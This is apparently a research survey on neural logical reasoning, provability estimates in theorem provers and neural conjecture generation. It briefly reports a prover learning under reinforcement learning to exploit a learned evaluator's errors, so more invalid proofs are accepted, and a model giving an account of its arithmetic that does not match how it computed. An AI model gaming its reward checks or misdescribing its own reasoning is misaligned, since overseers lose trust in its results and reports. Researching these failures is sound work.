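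| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
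| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-first, altered | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Each network did well on the kind of data it was trained on and much worse on the other. A network that had learned forward chaining would score about the same in every row, because the correct answer to a problem doesn't depend on how the problem was generated. Training on both kinds of data didn't fix this weakness. When Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the label-first method so that statements had more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%, close to guessing.

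Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned statistical features of the problems instead of reasoning. This conclusion may be slightly too strong for the rule-first network, which still scored above 99% on label-first problems up to depth 2. The network could have learned to apply one or two rules correctly while relying on statistics for longer chains.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

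Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with more rules have more true answers. For example, suppose A is a fact and the question is whether C is true. There are six possible rules with one condition: A → B, A → C, B → A, B → C, C → A and C → B. C is provable if the problem includes A → C, or both A → B and B → C.

| Number of rules | Possible problems | Problems where C is true | Share true |
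|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally common, 58% of the answers are "true". A classifier that answers "true" whenever there are three or more rules gets 85% right without using the content of the rules. On a test set of three-rule problems, half of them true, it would get 50% right.

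The rule-first data had the same pattern. With 38 rules, 49.9% of the answers were "true", and with 80 rules, 92.7% were. The clues Davis had found in equations were different because they came from the way the dataset was made. The link between the number of rules and the answer comes from logic itself, so any dataset will contain it unless its designers remove it.

One way to remove it is to discard examples until half the answers are "true" for every number of rules. In the small example, this means discarding six of the 13 true problems with three rules, and 11 of the 13 with four. All the problems with five or six rules are true, so they can't be balanced. Other clues remain even after balancing. Some rule concludes C in every true three-rule problem but in only three of the seven false ones, so a classifier that answers "true" whenever some rule concludes C gets 79% of the balanced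 three-rule problems right.

Zhang and colleagues balanced their data for up to 80 rules, which required generating ten times as many examples. At depth 6, the network trained on the original data scored 95.5% on original problems but 88.3% on balanced ones, so it had been using the number of rules. A network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on label-first problems of that depth, compared with 57.3% for the original network, so removing this clue helped but left most of the gap.

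Removing several clues together quickly requires too much data. Of the rule-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% were true. The share rose to 97.5% among those whose facts and rules also had an average length of 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives, and to 99.1% among those that also had exactly 58 rules. Balancing this last group means keeping the 0.9% that are false and an equal number of true ones, so it takes about 56 times as much data to get the same number of examples. Nobody can list every combination of features, either. Some features can't be balanced even in principle. For example, if a chain of two rules proves the statement, the statement is always true, so there are no false problems with that feature to keep.

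### Training on hard problems

Random problems can also be too easy. In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2021) translated RuleTaker into satisfiability problems and ran a standard solver on them. For the median problem, the solver never had to guess a variable's value. A network can therefore score well on RuleTaker without learning anything about search.

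To find harder problems, Richardson and Sabharwal used a known property of random formulas whose clauses each contain three variables or negated variables. Almost all such formulas are satisfiable when there are few clauses per variable, and almost none are when there are many. Near 4.26 clauses per variable, about half are satisfiable, solvers need the most search, and the number of clauses no longer helps predict the answer. They sampled formulas near this ratio and turned them into English rules such as "If carrot and not steak then apples".

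RoBERTa trained on RuleTaker scored 98.7% on ordinary RuleTaker problems but only 59.6% on hard ones in the same style, where guessing scores 50%. T5, another transformer, fell from 97.5% to 57.7%. The hard problems had only five to seven variables, which is very few for a solver.

Training on hard problems helped considerably. Richardson and Sabharwal trained three copies of T5 on ten-variable problems and tested them on problems with five to ten variables:

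| Training problems | Accuracy on easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| From the easy extremes | 88.4% | 77.1% |
| From the whole range | 89.7% | 78.7% |
| From the hard region | 92.4% | 86.4% |

Trained on about 150,000 mostly hard problems with 5 to 12 variables, T5 averaged 93.4% accuracy on new problems of the same sizes. On larger hard problems, its accuracy fell to 80.7% with 20 variables, 72.7% with 30, 61.4% with 40 and 51.8% with 50. Richardson and Sabharwal concluded that transformers were still far from learning a robust algorithm. A transformer that answers at once has a fixed number of layers, so it can't compute for longer on a harder problem, as NeuroSAT could by running more iterations.

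### Solvers use correlations too

One reply to these criticisms is that every practical reasoner uses correlations. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the heuristics in satisfiability solvers work well when they can exploit statistical features of a formula. For example, some solvers first assign the variable that occurs most often in the shortest clauses. On this view, a network that counts rules is doing something similar.

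A solver uses the correlation to decide what to try first and then checks the result, so a misleading correlation slows it down but doesn't produce a wrong answer. A truth classifier bases its answer on the correlation without checking it. If the networks used correlations as solvers do, unfamiliar problems would take them longer without making them less accurate. The SimpleLogic networks took the same time on every problem and were less accurate on unfamiliar ones, so the reply doesn't apply to them.

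Some models that write out their reasoning do better on satisfiability problems. Hazra and colleagues gave language models formulas with up to ten variables, mostly written as puzzles about ordering food for people with different tastes. The models had to find an assignment that satisfied the formula or report that none existed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell to about 10% accuracy on the hard problems. DeepSeek R1, a version of V3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, did better on the hard problems than the others did on the easy ones.

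The other models also did better when a larger share of all assignments satisfied the formula, as random guessing would. R1's accuracy did not depend on this share, and R1 wrote more on harder problems. Its text showed it trying values, hitting contradictions and revising earlier choices, often with the same heuristics that solvers use. But R1 sometimes overlooked a clause or stopped before it had tried every possibility, so it could still answer wrongly. Every model had instructions to work step by step, so R1's advantage came from how it had learned to reason, not merely from writing out steps.

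### Answering at once and writing out the steps

Theory suggests that written steps should help. Hazra and colleagues cite proofs that, assuming a standard conjecture about computation, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve satisfiability problems of every size, even when each clause has only two literals. A transformer can solve them with enough correct written steps.

In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to compare answering directly with writing out the deduction first. Each problem gives five implications between letters, such as K → F, C → D, B → C, A → B and D → E, and asks whether A → E follows. One version of the network outputs only 1 or 0, while the other writes the chain A → B, B → C, C → D, D → E before its answer. A network with just two layers that wrote the chain learned to find the next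 applicable rule and generalized to new problems. The networks that output only the answer failed to learn the task unless the method of generating problems had left a bias to exploit.

Large language models are harder to compare with and without written reasoning because many of them reason in writing even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 29 open-weight models answered at length a third of the time when told to show no working. In a commercial model with its reasoning mode off, written reasoning improved accuracy by 2.7 percentage points compared with asking for a direct answer, but by 16.0 points compared with forcing one. Many published comparisons may therefore underestimate how much written reasoning helps.

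Turning on reasoning improves accuracy more when a plausible guess is often wrong. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests whether models can identify who did what in sentences with several nested clauses. On hard questions about complex, implausible sentences, Claude's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 60.8% with reasoning on. This is a test of grammar, so it is only indirect evidence about logic.

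### Failures that remain

Models still do worse on larger problems when they reason in writing. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) asked 12 models to work step by step on pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that differ by one small edit. A model scores only if it gets both right, so one that always answers "satisfiable" scores 0 despite being right half the time. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50, although only about 20% of its runs finished at the larger size. Models without special training in reasoning typically scored below 20% with 25 or more variables. On formulas with two literals per clause, which are much easier to solve, GPT-5 still did well with 50 variables. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may fail only at larger sizes.

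Most of the models were heavily biased toward answering "satisfiable". *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that Llama3-70B, an extreme case, called 80% of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. NeuroSAT had been biased toward "unsatisfiable", and a program could usually confirm its "satisfiable" answers.

Language models that correctly call a formula satisfiable often can't give an assignment that satisfies it. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) tested seven open reasoning models on formulas with two literals per clause. On one family of satisfiable formulas with 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B answered "satisfiable" every time but gave a valid assignment in only 8.3% of cases. On unsatisfiable formulas, its accuracy fell from 91.7% with five clauses to 40.0% with 100. Shuffling the clauses changed the models'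 accuracy, though clause order doesn't affect whether a formula is satisfiable. Retelling the clauses as detective, spy or heist stories lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

Shortcuts also remain in newer datasets. *JustLogic* (2025) describes one in its benchmark of generated arguments, where the answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain". A rule that answers "uncertain" when the statement in question doesn't occur in the argument, and otherwise looks only for negations, scores 71.8% from the text alone. With access to the table of symbols that generated the problems, it scores 79.6%, more than seven of ten language models. The shortcut raised the scores of weaker models much more than that of GPT-5.5, the strongest. Removing the shortcut increased GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B from 24.2 to 34.1 points.

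*Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained on worked logical arguments also did well on two unfamiliar datasets, and interprets this as genuine reasoning ability. The SimpleLogic networks did not transfer in this way, so the result is evidence in the models' favor, but different datasets can share the same statistical clues.

A model's written reasoning also doesn't settle whether it reasoned or used a shortcut, because the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. On Putnam problems, models have occasionally written nonsensical steps and still reached the correct answer.

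## Estimating whether an unfinished proof can be completed, 2019 to 2026

Networks can also predict, more narrowly, whether a particular prover will finish a proof it has started. In a proof assistant, a prover usually works backward from the statement it has to prove, called the goal. It applies tactics, commands that replace a goal with subgoals that together imply it, until none are left. For example, *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives a proof that n + k ≤ m + k whenever n ≤ m. The induction tactic replaces this goal with two subgoals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1, both of which must be proved.

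A prover has to try many tactics because most don't lead to a proof. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) presents GPT-f, a prover that samples 32 tactics for each goal it works on. If every tactic left two subgoals, three rounds would produce 64³ = 262,144 subgoals. GPT-f normally works on only 128 goals per search, so it has to pick the ones it is most likely to prove.

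During a proof search, a provability estimate is the estimated chance that a particular prover will prove a particular goal within a given budget. Fermat's last theorem is true, but its estimate should be near zero for a prover that has 30 seconds to find a proof. In 2017, neural networks in the prover E scored clauses by how likely the final proof was to use them, whereas a provability estimate scores what remains to be proved. Researchers can use the estimate to guide a search or to reward a program for proposing conjectures that a prover can barely prove.

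### Labels from the prover's own attempts

GPT-f is a transformer that writes proofs for Metamath, a proof assistant whose only rule is substitution. Polu and Sutskever ran GPT-f's proof search on theorems from the training set and labeled every goal that came up in these searches P if the search proved it and N if it did not. They then trained the model to predict the label from the goal alone, and used the probability it gave to P as the estimate of whether the goal could be proved. They used these estimates to guide new searches, collected new labels, and trained the model again.

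The label N applies both to false goals and to true goals that the search didn't prove in the time it had. A stronger prover may later prove some of these true goals, and the correct estimate for them then rises even though the goals haven't changed. When a goal received both labels, Polu and Sutskever kept P.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the final version of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps each. Earlier versions solved a smaller share even with far more search, so many of these problems would have been labeled as failures based on those versions' attempts.

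A failed search can also provide almost no evidence about whether a statement is true. Some problems at the 2024 Olympiad asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Hubert and colleagues had a language model propose hundreds of answers and gave AlphaProof ten minutes to disprove each one. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

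Lample and colleagues used softer labels for their prover, Evariste. A proved goal gets 1, and a goal on which every tactic has failed gets 0. An open goal that the search has visited many times gets the average value the search assigned to its best tactic, say 0.4. This avoids labeling every unfinished goal a failure, but part of the label then comes from the estimator's own earlier predictions.

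### Predicting one step, then imagining several

It is easier to determine whether a single proof step works, because the proof assistant can check it directly. *Mathematical Reasoning in Latent Space* (Lee, Szegedy and colleagues, 2019) studied rewrites in HOL Light. A rewrite uses a theorem to replace part of a formula with something equal to it. For example, rewriting 3² = z with x² = x · x gives 3 · 3 = z, but rewriting it with x + y = y + x fails because the formula contains no addition. Lee and colleagues counted a rewrite as successful if it finished within the time limit and changed the formula.

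Lee and colleagues' first network turns the formula and the rewriting theorem into two vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and predicts from these whether the rewrite will succeed. A second network predicts the vector of the rewritten formula. Feeding that prediction back in lets the system predict the results of several rewrites in a row without writing down the formulas in between. A third network translates between the vectors that the first two use. To test this, Lee and colleagues carried out the same rewrites in HOL Light and checked whether they could use the predicted vector to predict which further rewrites would work on the real result.

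The predictions got worse with each simulated step. After four steps, their AUROC was much lower than at the start but still well above that of a baseline that received the vector of an unrelated formula. That baseline does better than chance because a few theorems can rewrite a great many formulas and most can rewrite very few. Some of the decline occurred because the networks had trained only on theorems from the library, so they did worse on rewritten formulas even when they were given the real ones.

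Lee and colleagues took this to suggest that a system might sketch whole proofs in vectors and return to formulas only to check the proofs. But whether a rewrite applies depends mainly on which patterns a formula contains. A vector could encode those patterns for four steps without encoding whether the formula is true or how hard it would be to prove.

### One goal, two subgoals

Suppose an estimator scores the two subgoals of a proof by induction, giving 0.9 to the case k = 0 and 0.3 to the step from k to k + 1. Proving the original goal requires both, so GPT-f and Evariste would multiply the scores to get 0.27. *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search* (Gauthier, 2021) uses the same rule and adds a provability estimate to TacticToe, a prover for the proof assistant HOL4.

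Multiplying assumes that the outcomes are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of proving both could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3, and it is 0.3 if the prover always proves the easier subgoal when it proves the harder one. Subgoals of one theorem are often about the same objects, and a prover that is good at one is probably good at the other, so the product is more likely to be too low than too high. The assumption matters much more with more subgoals. For ten subgoals scored 0.9 each, the product is 0.35, but the true chance could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

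The provers also divide their effort differently between the two subgoals. TacticToe visits unproved subgoals about equally often, Evariste extends both at once, and AlphaProof favors the harder one. AlphaProof ranks subgoals by 1 minus the score, here 0.7 against 0.1, plus a bonus for those it has rarely visited. If each attempt takes an hour and the outcomes are independent, starting with the harder subgoal takes 1.3 hours on average instead of 1.9, because the prover goes on to the second subgoal 30% of the time instead of 90%.

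AlphaProof's scores represent predicted proof length, not probability. Its network predicts how many tactics the rest of the proof needs, and the search converts a prediction of T tactics into a score of 0.99ᵀ⁻¹, where 0.99 is Hubert and colleagues' discount factor. A score of 0.9 means about 11 more tactics, and a score of 0.3 about 121. When a proof splits into two branches with these scores, AlphaProof passes the longer branch's score, 0.3, back up the search tree instead of the product. The product would be 0.27, which corresponds to about 132 tactics, so multiplying the scores is nearly the same as adding the two lengths.

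Hubert and colleagues call adding the lengths of a proof's branches the more natural choice, but they used the length of the longest branch because it rewards tactics that split a goal evenly. A split into branches of 66 and 66 tactics has the same total as one into 11 and 121, so adding the lengths would score both the same. AlphaProof scores the even split at 0.52 and the uneven one at 0.3.

### How much the estimate helps

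The best evidence that an estimate is useful comes from running the same prover with and without it. The table gives the share of theorems proved in each comparison.

| Prover and test | Without the estimate | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, 160 million parameters, round 1 | 38.2% | 39.3% |
| GPT-f, 160 million parameters, round 2 | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-f, 700 million parameters, round 1 | 42.2% | 44.6% |
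| GPT-f, 700 million parameters, round 2 | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| TacticToe, HOL4 library | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| Evariste, Metamath validation set | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| Evariste, Metamath test set | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| Evariste, identities | 65.6% | 78.1% |

The estimate helped every time, but usually by only a few points. Without it, GPT-f works first on goals reached through tactics to which it assigned high probability, which reflects how natural the path looks rather than whether the goal can be proved. Round 1 is the fairer comparison for GPT-f, because the new training proofs for both versions came from searches without the estimate. The gains in that round were 1.1 and 2.4 points on about 1,000 theorems. By round 2, the estimate had also guided the searches that supplied new training proofs, so the larger gains of 2.4 and 4.1 points reflect both better search and better training data.

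TacticToe's estimator is a neural network that follows the tree structure of a formula. Gauthier took its examples from the search trees of 8,812 successful proofs, which contained 34,021 proved goals and 154,388 others. The network was right on 84.7% of held-out goals, only slightly better than the roughly 82% it would get by answering "not provable" every time. Gauthier split the data by goal rather than by theorem, so goals from the same search could appear in both training and testing.

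The estimate's effect on the search is better evidence. With 30 seconds for each of 15,948 theorems, TacticToe proved 8,812 with a constant reward in place of the estimate and 8,913 with the estimate, gaining 239 theorems and losing 138. An imbalance this large would be very unlikely if the estimate had made no difference. The training data did not include search trees for the 239 new theorems, because earlier searches for their proofs had failed. It did include search trees for the 138 lost theorems, yet the estimate still led the search away from proofs that it used to find. The network's running time may have caused part of the loss, since creating new nodes took 13.3% of the search time with the network and 3.7% without it.

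In a version of Evariste without the learned estimate, Lample and colleagues assigned a value of 0.5 to every leaf of a partial proof, meaning every goal where the proof currently stops. Evariste multiplies these values, so this version still favors partial proofs with fewer leaves. The learned estimate's gain of 5.2 points on the Metamath test set is more convincing because it is an improvement over counting goals.

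Lample and colleagues also tried hard labels, which count every unproved goal as 0. This made no difference on the Metamath test set. On 160 identities such as cosh(3x) = 4cosh(x)³ − 3cosh(x), the prover solved 125 with soft labels, 105 without an estimate and 101 with hard labels. They concluded that hard labels are too pessimistic. The four-identity gap is too small to show that hard labels are worse than no estimate, but solving 24 fewer than with soft labels suggests that counting true but unproved goals as failures can cancel the whole benefit of the estimate. The identities were much harder than the random theorems on which the prover had first trained, so early searches would have left many true goals unproved.

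Hubert and colleagues give no such comparison for AlphaProof, so its results at the Olympiad don't show how much the value estimate contributed.

### Counting the steps that remain

AlphaProof trains its value estimate only on successful proofs and disproofs, so that true statements it failed to prove are not labeled as failures. Because the estimate is not trained on goals that are dead ends, it predicts how long the rest of a proof will be if the prover can finish it.

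George, Huang and colleagues (2025) take the same approach with a much smaller model in *LeanProgress*. They ran an existing prover on Lean theorems, kept the shortest proof it found for each, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to predict how many steps were left at each point. Because most of these proofs took only one or two steps, they kept 1% of the data from proofs of up to five steps and all of it from proofs of more than 20, which raised the average length from 2.5 to 10.1 steps. They did not divide any theorem's data between the training and test sets.

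| Length of the proof | Accuracy, current goal only | Accuracy, with earlier tactics | Mean error in steps, current goal only | Mean error in steps, with earlier tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 70.5% | 78.5% | 1.48 | 1.12 |
| 6–10 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 3.05 | 2.95 |
| 11–15 | 49.2% | 69.8% | 6.95 | 4.15 |
| 16–20 | 61.8% | 75.4% | 4.25 | 2.85 |
| Over 20 | 61.1% | 78.2% | 8.45 | 5.05 |
| All | 62.5% | 75.8% | 5.08 | 3.15 |

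Seeing the earlier tactics helped most with long proofs. George and colleagues suggest that these tactics show the proof's strategy. A simpler explanation is that they show how long the proof already is. A proof that has reached 20 tactics must belong to the longest group, which makes up 42% of the test data, and the model may have learned how such proofs usually continue.

Combining the predictions with the prover's usual ranking gave a 3.8% improvement on mathlib over a baseline of 41.4%. The model was trained only on proof states from successful proofs, and no correct prediction exists for a false subgoal. It can therefore help a search choose between promising branches, but it was not trained to recognize branches that cannot lead to a proof.

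### Judging a proof that is already written

In October 2026, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues published *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, which describes a network that predicts whether Lean will accept a complete proof. Lean can check this routinely by following the written steps, so the network's only advantage over Lean is speed. Judging a bare statement is harder because it requires considering every possible proof and counterexample, and Church's theorem rules out a program that decides every first-order statement.

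A rejected proof also doesn't show whether its statement is true, because every true theorem has many wrong proofs. For example, ProofNet consists of undergraduate theorems, but only 9.0% of the proofs that three public provers wrote for them were valid. For the competition problems in miniF2F, 61.7% were valid.

Milikic and colleagues trained their models on 4.84 million Lean programs and tested them on 68,932 others, of which 40.8% were valid. Two of the models give a verdict directly. ModernBERT has 395 million parameters, and the one-token model is a language model with 8 billion parameters that outputs only "true" or "false". The feedback model, which has 4 billion parameters, imitates Lean by copying out the proof and writing down the remaining goal as it changes from tactic to tactic, stopping if it predicts an error. The most practical system is a cascade, which accepts a proof only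 if the one-token model and then the feedback model both accept it.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always "invalid" | 59.2% | 0.5 |
| ModernBERT | 58.6% | 0.862 |
| One-token model, cut-off 0.5 | 75.2% | 0.905 |
| One-token model, cut-off 0.86 | 83.1% | 0.905 |
| Feedback model | 85.1% | not given |
| Feedback model, at least four of five runs accept | 87.4% | 0.919 |
| Cascade | 87.8% | not given |
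| Cascade, at least four of five feedback runs accept | 88.8% | not given |

ModernBERT was slightly less accurate than a constant guess despite its high AUROC, because 0.5 was the wrong cut-off for its scores. The feedback model beat the one-token model despite being half its size, which fits the earlier finding that networks do better on logic when they write out the steps. The cascade's accuracy varied less across provers, ranging from 86.5% to 89.3%, while the one-token model's ranged from 68.8% to 81.9% at a cut-off of 0.5.

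The cascade errs mostly by accepting invalid proofs. It recognized 97.4% of the valid proofs, but this figure and its accuracy imply that about 22% of the proofs it accepted were invalid. Errors missed by the feedback model may explain this. Among 2,004 programs examined more closely, the model's notes matched Lean's almost perfectly on valid proofs but much less well on invalid ones, and it accepted 260 of the 1,002 invalid proofs without flagging any error. A model can follow a correct proof partly by expecting each step to work, which doesn't help it find a step that fails.

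Even so, the predictions can reduce the amount of checking needed. Milikic and colleagues considered the case where Lean can check only one candidate proof per problem. On ProofNet problems with at least one valid candidate, picking with the evaluators' help found a valid proof 57.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a random pick.

The evaluators can also supply rewards when a prover trains by reinforcement learning. Lean took about 420 seconds to check a batch of 1,024 proofs, with a limit of 60 seconds per proof. Milikic and colleagues instead stopped Lean after about 90 seconds, kept the results it had produced, and used the cascade's predictions for the other 57% of proofs. This shortened training steps by 31%, and the prover then solved 62.2% of miniF2F problems on the first try, compared with 62.4% after training on Lean's results alone. Cutting Lean's limit to 13 seconds per proof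 saved as much time, but the prover then solved only 59.8%, 2.4 points less than with the predictions.

Time limits caused wrong labels here too. When Milikic and colleagues gave Lean ten minutes for each of 870 proofs that had timed out, it finished checking 797, and 58.1% of those were valid. Under the original limit, these valid proofs would have counted as failures, but the cascade accepted 80.1% of them.

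But a prover trained on an evaluator's verdicts can learn to exploit the evaluator's mistakes. The cascade accepted 17.8% of invalid proofs after 25 training steps and 28.9% after 250, even though Lean still supplied about 43% of the rewards. In runs that used the weaker evaluators, the one-token model accepted 74.1% of invalid proofs at step 250, and ModernBERT accepted 99.6%.

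## Generating conjectures and filtering them, 2016 to 2026

A provability estimator scores a goal that a prover already has, while a conjecture generator produces the statement itself. That statement can be true, novel or interesting without being all three. The equation 7,919 + 7,927 = 15,846 is true and perhaps novel, but it isn't interesting. Goldbach's conjecture is interesting but not novel, since it dates from 1742. The claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime would be interesting if true, but it is false.

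Truth, novelty and interest need separate tests. A proof shows that a statement is true, but a failed search for one shows very little. Novelty depends on what the statement is compared with, since a statement missing from a formal library can still appear in an old journal. Interest has no agreed definition, so researchers measure substitutes, such as how often later proofs use a statement, how hard it is to prove, or whether judges like it.

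The first conjecture generators used no neural networks. Douglas Lenat's AM (1976) started from basic notions about sets and used hand-written rules to form new concepts, look for patterns in their examples and rate how interesting they were. Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from the 1980s, proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs. It kept only those that held for every graph in its collection and, as a simple test of interest, gave a tighter bound than the others for at least one of those graphs. Urban and Jakubův (2020), in *First Neural Conjecturing Datasets and Experiments*, note that AM's successors typically relied on such heuristics or on limited brute-force enumeration.

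### Analogies between theories

In 2016, Gauthier, Kaliszyk and Urban generated conjectures from analogies within Mizar's library (*Initial Experiments with Statistical Conjecturing over Large Formal Corpora*). Their program looks for theorems with the same shape. For example, x = x + 0 for whole numbers and x = x × 1 for real numbers become the same formula if a blank replaces each specific symbol. This pairs + with × and 0 with 1. The more theorems support two pairings together, the more strongly the program links those pairings. It then generates a conjecture by applying a set of strongly linked pairings to another theorem.

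Replacing × with ∩ and + with ∪ turns a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c into A ∩ (B ∪ C) = (A ∩ B) ∪ (A ∩ C), which is true. But similar notions don't share every property. For example, every number x has a y with x + y = 0, but if the empty set ∅ also replaces 0, this becomes the false claim that every set X has a Y with X ∪ Y = ∅.

Gauthier and colleagues gave the prover Vampire ten seconds for each of 73,535 such conjectures, and it proved 7,346 (10%). After they removed tautologies and simple consequences of a single known fact, 4,464 remained. They don't report how many conjectures were well formed, but this matters less for a method that only swaps symbols in existing theorems. The unproved 90% are an unknown mix of false statements and true ones that were too hard for Vampire.

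One of the remaining conjectures states that every empty subset of a real linear space is convex, meaning it contains the segment between any two of its points. The program derived it from a theorem about "circled" sets, which contain every copy of themselves scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. Gauthier and colleagues call the result reasonably interesting, although it holds only because an empty set has no points to check.

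They also tested whether conjectures could help prove other theorems. They took 22,069 Mizar theorems that no earlier automated attempt had proved and used analogies to translate each into about 20 related statements. Vampire proved 2.2% of the 441,242 translations. The program then translated the facts used in the nontrivial proofs back into the original terms, which gave 2,170 provable new lemmas for 500 of the hard theorems. With these lemmas, Vampire proved only one theorem that it couldn't prove without them even in an hour. In that case, the program had swapped addition for subtraction and so reconstructed the next theorem in the library, whose proof contained the missing idea.

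### Language models trained on Mizar

Urban and Jakubův trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 28,271 proofs by the prover E. Each training example is a theorem followed by the facts E used to prove it. Given a new theorem, the trained model writes a list of facts symbol by symbol, so it can name facts that don't exist in the library.

How often this happens depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At low temperatures, almost every fact was an existing Mizar theorem, so the model was only doing premise selection. At higher temperatures it wrote new formulas that still made sense, and at even higher ones it wrote formulas that Mizar could not parse.

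In the main experiment, GPT-2 wrote 193,320 distinct lists. Of these, 108,564 contained only existing facts and 44,524 contained at least one new formula. Urban and Jakubův don't account for the other 40,232, so the share of well-formed output is unknown. For 34,675 of the lists with new formulas, E showed that the theorem did not follow from the list, and for 1,515 it found a proof.

A proof that uses a generated formula does not establish the theorem if that formula is false. For the theorem that the secant function is increasing between 0 and π/2, GPT-2 generated the conjectures that the secant is differentiable there and that every differentiable function is increasing. Together they imply the theorem, but the second is false.

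Urban and Jakubův therefore also tried to prove the new formulas. Of the 52,515 well-formed formulas, 33,100 were distinct. E found between 9,000 and 10,000 proofs, depending on its settings, or 17% to 19% of the 52,515. The longest proof showed that −∞ is not empty, which is meaningful only because Mizar encodes −∞ as a set.

A better conjecture generalized a theorem about finite groups to all groups: if N is a subgroup of the center of G, so that its elements commute with everything in G, and G/N is cyclic, then G is commutative. E did not find a proof, but two algebraists confirmed that one exists. Since G/N is cyclic, G has an element g such that every element of G can be written as gᵏn with n in N. Two such elements, gᵃm and gᵇn, have the product gᵃ⁺ᵇmn in either order, because m and n commute with everything in G. A filter that kept only the conjectures E could prove would have discarded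 this one and kept the one about −∞.

### Filling gaps in formulas

In *Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training* (2021), Rabe, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on theorems and intermediate goals from HOL Light. They hid part of each formula and trained the model to fill it in. The hidden part was always a complete expression, so in a + b = c + d it could be a + b, but not "= c +". Models trained to fill in arbitrary stretches of symbols rarely produced anything that parsed, because they did not learn where an expression ends.

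To generate conjectures, Rabe and colleagues hid the assumption of a theorem, one side of an equation, or the whole statement, and had a model fill in what was missing. An answer that differs from the original can still give a true statement. For example, if the model is asked for an assumption that makes a + x = a + y true, the expected answer is x = y, but y = x and "x = 0 and y = 0" also work. The researchers sent the resulting statements to DeepHOL, a prover that could prove about 58% of the human theorems in their validation set.

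| Method | Proved or already known | Proved and new |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| Urban and Jakubův, well-formed new formulas | 17–19% | 17–19% |
| Rabe and colleagues, missing assumption | 30.3% | 27.8% |
| Rabe and colleagues, missing side of an equation | 16.7% | 13.7% |
| Rabe and colleagues, whole theorem | 60.2% | 30.3% |

The methods can't be ranked from these rows because the provers and the tests of novelty differed. Gauthier and colleagues removed simple consequences of any single known fact. Rabe and colleagues removed only exact copies of the original answers or of training statements, so a known theorem with renamed variables counted as new. They don't report how many of their outputs were well formed.

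A model can also score highly on truth by repeating what it has seen. In an earlier version of the paper, *Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training* (2020), one model wrote whole theorems that were provable or already known 97.75% of the time, but only 0.59% of its output was both provable and new. A model can also score highly by writing trivial statements, such as "False implies P", which is true for every P, or x = x, which is true for every x. Rabe and colleagues found several such answers.

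To filter these out, they added the proved conjectures to the library, let DeepHOL search for proofs of other theorems, and counted a conjecture as useful if some proof needed it. By this test, 505 of 813 conjectures about assumptions were useful, as were 831 of 1,811 equations and 54 of 172 whole theorems. Bengio and Whitammer's proposal to value a theorem by what it makes provable is similar but more demanding, because this test counted a conjecture that was needed in just one of over 200,000 proofs, even if DeepHOL could have proved the same theorem without it.

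One of the most used conjectures is that if b = a + c, then a = b − c. People had proved this for vectors many times within longer proofs but had never added it to the library. Another is that a function that is zero everywhere on a set is integrable on that set. A manual search of the library found nothing closely related. Neither conjecture is new mathematics, since any mathematician would consider both obvious.

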